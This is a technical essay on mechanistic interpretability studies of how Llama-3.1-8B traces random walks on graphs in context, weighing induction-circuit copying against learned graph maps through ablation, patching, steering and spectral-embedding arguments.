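How much context a model needs also depends on how its layers were built. In their main comparison, Kapl and colleagues trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 separate layers throughout training. The depth-grown model began with four layers, and they repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36. Each copy could change afterwards. The looped model had 28 separate layers and ran eight of them twice for every token. By the end of training, all three models ran 36 layer steps, so the comparison tests the effect of duplicating or reusing layers, not of depth.

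On ordinary text, the grown and looped models were worse than the standard model at predicting early tokens, especially the first eight, but they improved more with further context. The grown model caught up at around 1,000 tokens and did better after that, while the looped model, which has fewer weights, never caught up. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the standard model widened with more worked examples in the prompt, reaching about seven percentage points with eight examples. The looped model also led the standard model, but its lead had almost disappeared with eight.

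Their test with invented formal languages is closer to graph tracing. Smaller grown and looped models with 12 layer steps predicted the legal next symbols better than a standard model after about 15 symbols of the first string. Their lead grew over the next few strings and peaked around the fourth. The looped model had hidden states of 256 numbers, while the grown and standard models had 128, so some of the looped model's advantage may come from its greater width.

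Another experiment suggests that extra depth isn't the cause. Kapl and colleagues trained small models to classify images of handwritten characters whose labels changed with every prompt, so the models could learn the right labels only from the examples in the prompt. The grown and looped models learned to do this earlier in training than a standard 12-layer model, but so did a standard model with only four layers. All of them eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

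Kapl and colleagues trained each of the large language models only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gaps. They also switched off attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This worsened late-token predictions more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, which suggests that their larger gains from context come at least partly from copying.

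## Whether the model copies earlier steps or uses a map of the graph

A map in the hidden states and a rise in accuracy could have the same cause without either depending on the other. Researchers have tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by switching off attention heads and by changing hidden states directly. The main alternative explanation for the accuracy is an induction circuit, in which two types of attention head together find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it.

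### How an induction circuit works

On the map where "apple" is in a corner next to "car" and "sand", a walk might begin apple, car, bird, car, apple. To copy, the model has to find the first "apple" and repeat the word after it, "car". This takes two attention heads in different layers.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends mostly to the previous position and adds information about the word there to the current position's residual stream. The state at the first "car" therefore contains information about "apple", the state at "bird" about "car", and the state at the second "car" about "bird".

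The head in the later layer is an induction head. At the final "apple", its query matches keys that contain a trace of "apple", and among the earlier positions only the first "car" has one. The head attends to that position and copies the identity of "car" to the final position, which makes "car" more likely as the next word. If the walk then goes to "sand" and back to "apple", two earlier positions contain a trace of "apple", so the head can divide its attention between them and raise the probability of both "car" and "sand".

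*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads as completing sequences of the form A, B, …, A with B. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two kinds of attention head are enough for this behaviour in a small two-layer model. Induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. The survey adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, which have more layers and feed-forward networks.

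This circuit could score highly on graph tracing without any information about rows, columns or distances. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so any word the circuit copies is a valid next word.

### Switching off attention heads

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi's 2026 post, claims that induction circuits are enough to explain the model's accuracy and that the map is a by-product of their previous-token heads. The conference abstract is worded more strongly, stating that the circuits can "fully" explain performance.

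To find the heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. The tokens were random, so a head couldn't score well by relying on knowledge of ordinary language. A token at position i in the second half first appeared at position i − 32, and the token after that one is at position i − 31. With a(i, j) as the share of attention that position i gives to position j, the two scores for a head are

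induction score = average of a(i, i − 31), with i from 33 to 64

previous-token score = average of a(i, i − 1), with i from 2 to 64

Arditi averaged these scores over 32 such sequences and ranked the model's 1,024 heads by each score. Arditi then set the output of the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads in one ranking to zero while the model read 1,400-token walks on the four-by-four grid. The accuracies are averages over 16 walks, one starting at each word. For comparison, Arditi also switched off four random sets of 32 heads, none from the top 32 in either ranking.

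| Heads switched off | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | lost |

Without the top induction heads, accuracy was lower but still rose as the context grew, whereas without the top previous-token heads it levelled off.

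These results show that the model depends heavily on about 3% of its heads for this task, but not that induction circuits account for all of its accuracy. Without its top 32 induction heads, Llama still reached twice the chance level of about 0.19 and kept improving. The remaining accuracy may come from weaker induction heads, since the cut-off at 32 is arbitrary, or from another mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more thorough test on a different task, predicting invented token sequences. With every induction head switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, but a model with three billion did slightly better than chance. Larger models may therefore have a second mechanism, though this result may not carry over to graph tracing.

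With 32 induction heads turned off, the pictures still showed the grid, but accuracy had fallen by more than half. So the map alone isn't enough to make good predictions, which is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' claim that the reorganized states let the model do well. But the model could still be using the map, because the induction heads might be the part that reads it. The heads' induction scores don't rule this out, because they measure where a head attends on repeated random tokens, not which information in the hidden states directs its attention during a walk.

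Switching off the previous-token heads removes both the first half of the copying circuit and the map. Accuracy should therefore fall whether the model copies earlier steps or uses a map, so this test can't show which it does.

### A grid from random vectors

Arditi's explanation of the map starts with previous-token heads, which add information about the previous token to the current token's state. In a walk on the graph, the previous token is always a neighbour, so the average of the states for "apple" is roughly "apple" plus the average of its neighbours, "car" and "sand".

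To check whether this is enough to draw a grid, Arditi built a toy model without any language model in it. Each of the 16 grid positions gets a vector eᵢ of 4,096 random numbers. A plot of their first two principal components is a shapeless cloud. The toy model then mixes each vector once with its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σⱼ eⱼ, with j running over the neighbours of i

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of i, and |N(i)| is how many there are. After this one step, a plot of the 16 new vectors shows a clear four-by-four grid.

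The distances explain why. Random vectors with this many entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so if the squared length of one vector is 1, the squared distance between any two is close to 2. Now take two neighbours in the middle of the grid, i and j, with four neighbours each. In ẽᵢ − ẽⱼ, the vector eᵢ has a coefficient of 1 − 1/4, because ẽⱼ also contains a quarter of it, and eⱼ has a coefficient of −3/4 for the same reason. The six other neighbours have coefficients of 1/4 or −1/4. The squared distance is therefore

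2 × (3/4)² + 6 × (1/4)² = 1.5

Opposite corners have two neighbours each and none in common, so their squared distance rises to 2 × 1² + 4 × (1/2)² = 3. Across the whole grid, squared distances range from 1.17 to 1.5 for neighbours and from 2.22 to 3 for all other pairs. One round of mixing is therefore enough to bring every word closer to all its neighbours than to any other word.

Mixing also lowers the normalized Dirichlet energy of the toy vectors, from about 0.20, the value for random placement, to about 0.11. The toy model produces this fall by adding vectors, with no search for a good arrangement, whereas Park and colleagues treated a fall in energy as a sign that the language model had worked out the structure of the graph.

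The mixing account predicts that individual hidden states, not just their averages, contain a trace of the previous word. Arditi tested this by plotting each of the last 200 states of a walk in the same two dimensions as the averages. States for "math" clustered by the previous word. Those that followed "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those that followed "egg" lay between the averages for "egg" and "math". If a state encoded only a word's fixed position on a map, it would not shift with the previous word.

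### What neighbour mixing leaves unexplained

The toy model simplifies attention heads by adding the previous state directly. A real head multiplies that state by two weight matrices and adds the result, W_O W_V hₜ₋₁. In Llama-3.1-8B, this product can pass on at most 128 of the state's 4,096 dimensions, and it may transform them heavily. Arditi also points out that the toy model has one step, while the real model has many heads and layers that repeatedly change the residual stream.

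A more serious gap, which Arditi also acknowledges, is that the grid appears late. Previous-token heads work from the second word on, so simple mixing should produce the grid early. Averaging over more states can't explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always average over the last 50 tokens of each walk. A neighbour comes just before each word throughout the walk, so mixing with the previous word predicts an equally clear grid after 200 tokens and after 1,400. But the grid was much clearer after 1,400 tokens, so something in the states themselves must change as the context grows.

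Induction heads are one candidate. At each new "apple", they bring in words that followed "apple" earlier, which are also its neighbours in the graph. This would be a second kind of neighbour mixing, and it could strengthen with every repetition. The grid survived without the top 32 induction heads, but Arditi's pictures come from the last 200 positions of long walks, so the grid might still take longer to form without those heads. Another candidate is Yang and colleagues' theory of repeated averaging across both the context and the layers.

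Arditi tested only the four-by-four grid. Ring prompts list random pairs of neighbours, so the word before the first word of a pair is usually not its neighbour. This weakens the effect but shouldn't remove it. Over many pairs, the unrelated words average out to nearly the same vector for every word on the ring, and a shift that all words share doesn't change their relative positions. The ring is therefore a fair test of how strong the mixing has to be, but running that test would require a toy model with realistic amounts of mixing.

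### Moving a word to another place on the map

Park and colleagues had already run an experiment that seems to support the idea that the model uses a map. If the first two principal components are a word's coordinates on that map, changing them should move the word, and the model should predict the neighbours of its new position.

Park and colleagues took the hidden state h of the last word in the prompt and chose another word j as the target. They averaged j's states over the last 200 tokens to get h̄ⱼ. They then replaced the first two components of h with those of h̄ⱼ and left the rest of the state alone. With u₁ and u₂ as vectors of length 1 along the two components, this amounts to

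h ← h + (u₁ · (h̄ⱼ − h)) u₁ + (u₂ · (h̄ⱼ − h)) u₂

They did this for 1,000 random prompts and every possible target, and counted how often the model's most probable next word was a neighbour of the target.

| Change to the last state | Ring | Grid | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |

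The scores without any change aren't zero, because a neighbour of the original word is sometimes also a neighbour of the target. Changing two directions out of 4,096 roughly tripled the score on the ring and the grid, so the directions that draw the map do affect the prediction. If researchers could read the map from the hidden states but the model didn't use it at all, moving along these directions should have had little effect.

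However, these directions carry information about the words themselves as well as their locations. In the toy model, each of the first two components is a weighted sum of word vectors in which neighbouring words have similar weights. Moving a state towards "bird" therefore adds some of the vector for "bird" and some of the vectors for its neighbours. The added "bird" vector could lead later induction heads to attend to the words that followed "bird" in the prompt, and the added neighbour vectors could directly raise the probabilities of those neighbours. The model would then predict neighbours of "bird" without using the components as coordinates. A random vector is a poor control for this because it contains almost none of the vectors for "bird" or its neighbours.

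The third component gives this reading some support. A flat map needs only two coordinates, yet moving a third component raised the score from 57% to 68% on the grid and from 61% to 77% on the ring. Other directions that distinguish the words evidently matter too. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and the experiments a proof of concept.

### Removing the map

The blogger jackransome instead tried deleting the map to see whether accuracy would drop. This is complicated because the map doesn't always lie in the same directions of the hidden state.

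jackransome ran the experiment ten times in each of three versions and compared the planes in which the maps lay. The comparison used chordal distance, which is 0 for identical planes and about 1.41 on average for two random planes in 4,096 dimensions. When the words and their places stayed the same, the planes were very similar. When both changed, the planes had almost nothing in common. The surprise was the version with the same words in new places, where the planes again barely matched. If the model had a fixed set of directions for "left" and "up", moving the words around wouldn't matter. Neighbour mixing explains the result easily, since a word's average state depends on which neighbours it has, and jackransome credits Arditi's account for this.

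For the deletion test, jackransome kept the words and places fixed and combined the ten planes into three directions that held 93.3% of their variation. On ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, accuracy averaged over all positions was 89.4% for the unchanged model, 89.7% with three random directions removed, and 69.5% with the three map directions removed.

jackransome then combined this with the removal of what the post calls copy heads. The accuracies match those for Arditi's previous-token heads. (The post describes Arditi as finding that the grid disappears without induction heads, but in Arditi's pictures it disappears only without previous-token heads.) With the top two copy heads off, removing the map directions lowered accuracy further. With the top 32 off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the map directions as well brought it to 20%, just above the chance level of 18.8%. jackransome concludes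 that the copy heads do most of the work, but that the map is a significant part of how they do it.

That conclusion may be right, but the experiment has the same problem as the one that moved a word, because the three directions also help the model tell the words apart. An induction head has to match "apple" with earlier traces of "apple", and it would do this less well if removing the directions made "apple" and "sand" more alike. Removing three random directions is again a weak control, because they make up less than 0.1% of the space and probably carry very little that the model uses. A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the same 16 words equally well but don't follow the grid.

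The combined test gives a reason for doubt. In Arditi's pictures, switching off the top 32 previous-token heads destroys the map, yet also removing the map directions lowered performance by another eight percentage points. Either part of the map survives without showing in the pictures, or these directions hold something else that the task needs.

### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn and colleagues test the two accounts against each other with prompts that mix two graphs. Each prompt consists of 100-token segments, each from a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 nodes. In one version, both graphs use the same 16 words, so "apple" has different neighbours on the grid and on the ring. They conclude that Llama-3.1-8B both copies and infers structure, based on several kinds of evidence that vary considerably in strength.

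When half of the segments came from each graph, the average hidden states showed the grid in some principal components and the ring in others. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would instead produce a single blend of the two, and stress that the two maps lie in perpendicular directions. But principal components are perpendicular by definition, so any two structures that appear in different components will be too. A blend can also look like two maps, because if each word's average state mixes its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, the states will vary smoothly along the grid in some directions and along the ring in others. Applying the toy model to both graphs at once would show whether simple mixing is enough to produce both maps, and would take very little computing time.

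They also found that the model learned the ring with less context than the grid. In their version of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a graph that takes more bits to describe starts with lower odds. They count 4 bits per edge, so the ring's 16 edges take 64 bits and the grid's 24 take 96. They argue that copying heads would treat both graphs alike, but copying would also favour the ring. Because the ring has fewer pairs of neighbours, a walk of a given length repeats each pair 1.5 times as often as on the grid, which gives an induction circuit more to copy.

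#### Patching

Activation patching provides more direct evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. In each pair, the clean prompt came from one graph and the corrupted prompt came from the other, but both ended with the same word. The researchers saved the last word's hidden state from the clean run and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed the corrupted prompt.

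To measure the result, they took the model's average score for the word's neighbours on the clean graph and subtracted its average score for the neighbours on the corrupted graph. If Δ is this difference, the effect of the patch is

effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model's output favours the clean graph's neighbours as strongly as in the clean run. The average effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

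The large effects in the late layers are only weak evidence that the model uses a map of the graph. By layer 30 of 32, the model's prediction is nearly complete, so inserting the clean state there transfers the answer no matter how the clean run arrived at it. A model that only copied earlier steps would also give an effect close to 1. Layer 16 is more informative, but any induction heads before it would already have added the clean prompt's successors to the state.

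Kowalyshyn and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at "held-out" edges, which connect the last word to neighbours on the clean graph but did not appear in the corrupted prompt. For these edges, the difference in scores was −2.8 after patching at layer 16, 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They take the positive values as a sign that the patched state supports predictions for unseen edges.

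The edges were missing only from the corrupted prompt. The patched state comes from the clean prompt, which is long enough to cross each edge dozens of times and so almost certainly included these edges. Induction heads in the clean run could have copied them into the state before the transfer. The test would work only if the edges were missing from the clean prompt as well.

#### Steering

Steering avoids some of these problems because it uses one vector for many prompts and can't carry over the answer from any single prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the last word's hidden state over 1,000 grid prompts, subtracted the average over 1,000 ring prompts, and added multiples of the difference to the last word's hidden state in new ring prompts. At five times its natural size, this vector moved the predictions 45% of the way from the ring to the grid. Subtracting it moved them the other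 way. A random vector of the same length had an effect of 2%, and a vector from prompts with shuffled grid and ring labels had almost none.

This is the study's best evidence that some general signal for "grid" or "ring" affects the output. The signal is weak, though, since the vector at its natural size achieved only about 9%. The vector also had much less effect on the held-out edges. Such a signal could make the model more likely to output one set of copied successors than another without containing a map. If each word had the same place in all the prompts, the vector might also reflect how often words occur, since word frequencies are uneven on the grid and uniform on the ring.

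#### The energy measurement

Kowalyshyn and colleagues expected the states of neighbouring nodes to move closer together as the context grew, which would lower a normalized form of the Dirichlet energy. The energy instead rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of the predicted fall. They still write that the geometry changes as predictions improve, a claim based on the pictures rather than this measurement.

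On a 16-node ring, this measure would be about 1.07 if the states were unrelated. Neighbours were therefore already closer together than average in the short context, and they did not get closer afterwards. Previous-token heads would produce this early closeness, since they work from the start. But neither account explains why the picture became clearer while the energy stayed about the same.

### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

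Later studies have mostly changed the task so that copying no longer gives the answer. Lepori and colleagues, for instance, ask for a word two steps away. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adopts this two-step task because a model can solve the one-step version by copying from the walk. *Context Is King* (2026) reports evidence from patching that models use a map of the relations between concepts, though not in graph tracing. These studies test whether a model can use a map, but a model that can use one might still copy whenever copying is enough.

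The experiment in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* with several words for each node comes closer, because the model favoured valid pairs of words that had never occurred together. Exact copying can't produce this result, but a looser kind of copying might. Words for the same node have the same neighbours, so neighbour mixing would make their hidden states similar. An induction head could then match one word with the other and copy what had followed it. The model would be using the map to copy, so the two explanations would be compatible, and jackransome's conclusion would be close to the truth.

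A simple change to the original task would test whether the model can infer edges it has not seen. The walk would cover the other 15 words for 1,000 tokens or more without entering the corner where "apple" belongs, then step from "car" to "apple" for the first time. At that point, the prompt would contain no earlier step from "apple" to copy. Predicting "car" next would not show that the model has a map, because going back is always valid. But a model with a map of the whole grid could infer that "apple" fills the empty corner and that its other neighbour must be "sand".

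The right test compares the probability of "sand" with those of three other words that are also three steps from "apple" along the edges shown so far. If "sand" is clearly more probable than these words, the model has used the shape of the grid. If it isn't, the model may only copy, or it may have a looser map that contains only the edges it has seen. The test requires tracking which words the walk has left before, which the copying reference from Kapl and colleagues already does.

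To test whether the model uses the map for ordinary steps, researchers need an intervention that changes a word's place on the map but not its identity. They could run the same 16 words in many random arrangements and average each word's state across them. The parts of the state that reflect the word's places and neighbours would largely cancel out, leaving mainly the part that reflects its identity. Subtracting this average from the word's average state in one prompt would leave the part that depends on the graph.

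Researchers could then give "apple" the graph-dependent part of the representation of "bird" while keeping the identity of "apple" intact. They would do this in a layer before the main induction heads, so that the transferred part doesn't include successors those heads have copied. The model should still predict "car" and "sand" if it copies by matching words, but should predict the neighbours of "bird" if it reads the next word from the map. Repeating the test with the induction heads switched off would show whether those heads read the map.

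## Why averaging over context and layers produces a map of the graph

Some process in the model's layers has to produce the map, whether or not the model uses it. Park and colleagues suggested that the model searches for an arrangement of the words with low Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours in the graph. Yang and colleagues instead derive the map from repeated averaging, with no search. Both explanations use the fact that any arrangement of words on a graph can be split into smooth and jagged patterns.

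### The graph Laplacian

Assigning one number to each node of a graph creates a pattern, which is smooth if neighbouring nodes have similar numbers and jagged if they have very different ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, each word's average hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the average states of all the words form 4,096 patterns, one per entry.

The graph Laplacian is a matrix for measuring how smooth a pattern is:

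L = D − A

A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. D has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the path a–b–c, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

Multiplying a pattern x by L gives each node its own number times its number of neighbours, minus the sum of the neighbours' numbers. If a, b and c hold 0, 1 and 2, the result is −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying these values by the original ones and adding them up gives 2, which is the sum of the squared differences across the path's two edges. The same holds on any graph:

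xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², with each edge counted once

The lecture notes *Spectral Graph Drawing* treat each edge as a spring, so a jagged pattern stretches the springs more. Squaring each spring's stretch and adding the results over all edges gives a measure of jaggedness. Dirichlet energy is twice this sum, added up over all entries of the hidden state, because it counts every edge from both ends.

Some patterns keep their shape when multiplied by L and change only in size. These are the eigenvectors of L, and the factor by which each one changes is its eigenvalue. The path has three:

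| Values at a, b and c | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 3 |

More jagged eigenvectors have higher eigenvalues. Every pattern on the graph is a sum of eigenvectors, just as a sound is a sum of pure tones, so mathematicians also call smooth patterns low-frequency.

### Two patterns as coordinates

Drawing a graph requires a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each node. Koren (2005), in *Drawing Graphs by Eigenvectors*, takes these coordinates from the two smoothest patterns other than the constant one, a method that goes back to a 1970 algorithm by Hall. The result is called a spectral embedding.

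Koren shows that this drawing has the lowest normalized Dirichlet energy of any drawing in which the nodes are equally spread out along both axes and the axes are uncorrelated. The second condition prevents the vertical coordinate from repeating the horizontal one.

On a ring of ten nodes, numbered 0 to 9, the smoothest non-constant pattern rises and falls once around the ring. It gives node j the value cos(36° × j). An equally smooth pattern, sin(36° × j), is the same wave shifted by a quarter of the ring. Using the two values as coordinates places the ten nodes on a circle, with node 0 at (1, 0), node 1 at (0.81, 0.59) and node 5, directly opposite node 0, at (−1, 0).

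On the four-by-four grid, one of the two patterns has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 in the four columns, and the other has the same values in the four rows. Plotting each node with the two patterns as coordinates gives a grid of straight lines, but even in this ideal drawing the lines are closer together near the edges. The gap between the two middle lines is 0.77, and the outer gaps are 0.54.

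### Park and colleagues' theorem

Park and colleagues proved that states with the lowest possible energy would produce exactly this drawing, provided that they don't collapse. They arrange the average states in a matrix H, with one row per word. Any such matrix is a sum of separate parts, each with a pattern uₖ across the words, a direction in the hidden state and a size σₖ, called a singular value. The energy then splits up in the same way:

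E(H) = Σₖ σₖ² E(uₖ)

Without further conditions, the minimum is zero, reached when every word is in the same place. Park and colleagues therefore require the largest size to be at least ε₁, the next at least ε₂, and so on, where the ε values are positive and each is smaller than the one before.

The energy is lowest when every size is as small as allowed and the largest part has the constant pattern, which has the least energy. The second-largest part then has the smoothest non-constant pattern, and the third-largest has the next smoothest. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average over all words, which removes the constant part. The first two principal components of H are therefore the two patterns of the spectral embedding.

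Park and colleagues checked this against Llama-3.1-8B by measuring the absolute value of the cosine between its principal components and the patterns. A value of 1 means two patterns have the same shape. Two random patterns would average between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the size of the graph.

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
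| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

The squared cosine is the share of a component that its pattern explains, about 90% on the grid and 56% on the hexagonal lattice. The ring values come from layer 10 and the others from the last layer. On the grid and the ring, the two smoothest patterns are equally smooth, so any rotation of the pair is an equally good embedding, and the individual cosines depend on which rotation is used. Comparing the plane spanned by the two components with the plane spanned by the two patterns would avoid this.

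The high cosines confirm that the pictures are close to spectral embeddings, but they don't show that the states minimize energy. The theorem shows that energy-minimizing states have these embeddings as their principal components, but other states can have them too. Most of a set of states' variation can lie in other patterns, as long as the two smoothest patterns are each larger than any other single pattern. A single averaging step can produce such states.

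### What averaging does to a ring

Suppose that each word on the ten-node ring adds the average of its two neighbours' vectors to its own. The toy model in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* does the same on a grid. On the ring, we can calculate the effect exactly, because the update only multiplies each eigenvector by a number.

In the smoothest non-constant pattern, node 0 holds 1 and both its neighbours hold 0.81. Adding the neighbours' average to node 0's value gives 1.81. Node 1 holds 0.81 and its neighbours hold 1 and 0.31, so the same step gives 1.46, which is also 1.81 times its old value. The most jagged pattern alternates between 1 and −1. Each node's neighbours average to the negative of its own value, so the sum is 0 and one round of averaging removes the pattern.

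| Waves around the ring | Eigenvalue of L | Multiplier per round | Size after five rounds, relative to one wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.19 | 0.00001 |
| 5 (alternating) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the words start with random vectors, the two one-wave patterns account for an average of 22% of the variation between the words. They account for about 60% after one round of averaging and 96% after five. The circle is therefore present from the start as a small part of the random arrangement, and averaging increases its share of the variation.

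Each word's vector must be added to its neighbours' vectors, not replaced by them. If each vector were replaced by the average of its neighbours, the one-wave pattern would shrink to 0.81 of its size each round, while the alternating pattern would flip its sign and keep its size. After many rounds, a plot would show two clusters of alternate words instead of a ring. The grid has the same problem because its squares can be coloured like a chessboard. In a transformer, the residual stream prevents this by carrying each word's own vector forward.

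### Convergence as the context grows

A real model isn't given the neighbours in advance and has to collect them from the text through attention. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer to find out when attention amounts to the kind of averaging in the ring example. In their model, every occurrence of a word starts with the same vector, and each layer has one attention head followed by a transformation applied to each position separately. They leave out residual connections at first and add them in an appendix.

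Their main assumption is that attention depends on which words stand at two positions, not on the positions themselves. Each word x attends to a set of words f(x), and the head divides its attention among them roughly in proportion to how often each has appeared so far. The head also can't concentrate too much on the beginning of the text. At position k, the first j positions together receive at most ψj/k of the attention, where ψ is a constant. With ψ = 2, for example, the first 100 positions would receive at most 20% of the attention at position 1,000.

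Under these conditions, Yang and colleagues prove that the states of each word settle on a fixed vector as the walk continues. If zₓ is the fixed vector for word x, the state u at position k satisfies

‖uₖ − zₓ‖ ≤ γ / √k

The size of γ depends on the graph, the attention and, weakly, the length of the text. The square root comes from the random walk. The difference between a word's share of the first k tokens and its long-run share shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The same is true of the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. Attention follows these shares, so its output varies by a similar amount.

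An attention layer then has a simple effect on the fixed vectors. It replaces each one with an average over the words in f(x), weighted by their long-run frequencies π:

z′ₓ = Σ π_y z_y / Σ π_y, with y running over f(x)

This may explain why the map appears late, which simple mixing with the previous word does not. The upper limit on the error is about 2.6 times smaller at position 1,400 than at position 200, so early states may be too far from their fixed vectors to form a clear map. But we can't use the formula to calculate when the grid should appear, because it gives only an upper limit and γ isn't known for Llama.

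### Convergence across the layers

For the second half of their theory, Yang and colleagues assume that attention in every layer is a mixture of four kinds. A word may attend to occurrences of itself, to its neighbours, to all words equally, or to the first token of the text, where attention heads often put surplus attention. The last two kinds add the same vector to every word, which shifts the map without changing its shape, so only attention to the word itself and its neighbours affects the shape. Each layer therefore performs one round of averaging much like the one on the ring.

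The second theorem covers the limit in which the context becomes very long and then the number of layers grows. Each layer shrinks the ratio of the jagged part of the states to the smooth part by at least a fixed factor, so the jagged part becomes vanishingly small by comparison.

The feed-forward networks between the attention steps could undo this, so the theorem needs a condition on them. They may transform the states in complicated ways, but they must not amplify jagged patterns relative to smooth ones by more than averaging reduces them. On the ring, one round of averaging shrinks the two-wave patterns by a factor of 1.38 relative to the one-wave patterns. A network that increased their relative size by more than that would stop the picture from becoming a circle.

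Residual connections slow the process because they increase the weight of a word's own vector. If the neighbours' average had a tenth of the weight of the word's own vector, the multipliers on the ring would be 1.08 for one wave and 1.03 for two. Over 32 layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the two-wave patterns relative to the one-wave patterns would still fall to 0.22 of its original value. This is close to the 0.20 after five full rounds, so even weak averaging in each layer could be enough to produce the map.

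### Lost meanings, lasting energy and a bent grid

In this theory, words lose their original meanings gradually. Before any averaging, "apple" and "orange" have similar vectors because both are fruit. The words are placed on the ring at random, so this similarity is unrelated to their positions and is spread over both smooth and jagged patterns. Each layer weakens most of these patterns relative to the smoothest. This fits the ring pictures, where the two fruits move apart in deeper layers.

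The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. On the ring, the normalized energy starts at 0.22 on average for random vectors. It drops to 0.09 after one round and 0.04 after five, close to the lowest value a ring allows without a collapse. Yang and colleagues see the nonzero energy as an argument against energy minimization, since a model that only minimized energy could easily reach zero by making all states equal.

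However, their theorem leaves the constant pattern out of the comparison. On the ring, that pattern doubles each round, while the one-wave patterns grow by a factor of only 1.81. The differences between words therefore shrink relative to what the words have in common, to about 61% of their initial relative size after five rounds. After enough rounds, these differences would be tiny compared with the length of the words' vectors, and the map would be visible only after subtracting the average. A real model may avoid this collapse partly because it has a limited number of layers or its feed-forward networks counteract it.

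Yang and colleagues attribute the bent grid to the frequencies in the averaging formula. A word's frequency is proportional to its number of neighbours, so an edge between two middle words has a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, while an edge between a corner word and a side word has a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. They compared the picture these weights predict with Llama's states at positions 2,360 to 2,560, and the two look very similar.

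In the limit, the four-by-four grid bends even without the weights. With them, the two ends of a middle row lie about 6% further apart than the two corners of an outer row. If every neighbour counts equally, the difference is about 12%, because dividing by a word's number of neighbours already treats corners, sides and middles differently. The bend is therefore evidence for averaging, but not for averaging by frequency. The cosines can't distinguish the two kinds of averaging either, since the patterns for the straight grid and the two bent ones all have cosines above 0.99 with one another.

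### The noise experiment

Since averaging suppresses jagged patterns, Yang and colleagues predicted that occasional errors in the prompt would have little effect on a model's predictions. They tested this with walks in which each step had a 1% chance of jumping to a random word instead of a neighbour. They counted the invalid steps in a sliding 500-token window, both in the input and in the model's predictions.

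A window of 500 tokens contains about five jumps on average. On the four-by-four grid, roughly four of them would be invalid, and the other would land on a neighbouring word by chance. The number of errors in the input stayed about constant as the context grew, but the model made fewer invalid predictions and, with a long enough context, none.

The result agrees with the theory. If random jumps replaced 1% of the steps, the average over all words would make up 1% of the neighbours' average on the ring. The multiplier for the one-wave patterns would fall from 1.81 to about 1.80, so the circle would keep its shape.

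But a model that copies earlier steps would also pass this test. After 1,000 tokens on the grid, the walk has left each word about 62 times, and only about four in ten words have ever had an invalid successor. Each valid successor has followed its word many times, so a model that predicts the most frequent successor would ignore the errors. The experiment also measured only predictions, while the theory describes hidden states and doesn't explain how the model turns them into predictions. A more direct test would measure whether noise in the walk leaves the map unchanged.

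### How well the assumptions fit a real model

Yang and colleagues take the attention maps as given rather than deriving them from the hidden states or from training. This leaves a large part of the explanation open, because once a word attends to its neighbours, the attention already contains the edges of the graph. The theorems show only how those edges get from the attention into the states. Yang and colleagues name training as the next step.

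To check the assumption, Yang and colleagues measured where attention goes in Llama-3.1-8B. More than 72% of it went to the same word, neighbouring words or the first token. If attention were spread evenly over a long walk on the four-by-four grid, about 28% would go to the same word and its neighbours, so the measured figure is well above chance. But that figure includes attention to the first token, which contributes nothing to the map. The share that goes to neighbours alone would be more informative.

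The measurement also doesn't test whether attention is divided in proportion to word frequency, as the theory assumes. Previous-token heads break this assumption because they attend almost entirely to a single neighbour, but their attention still counts toward the 72%. In Arditi's pictures, the grid disappeared without these heads, so the theory's assumptions exclude what may be the main source of the map.

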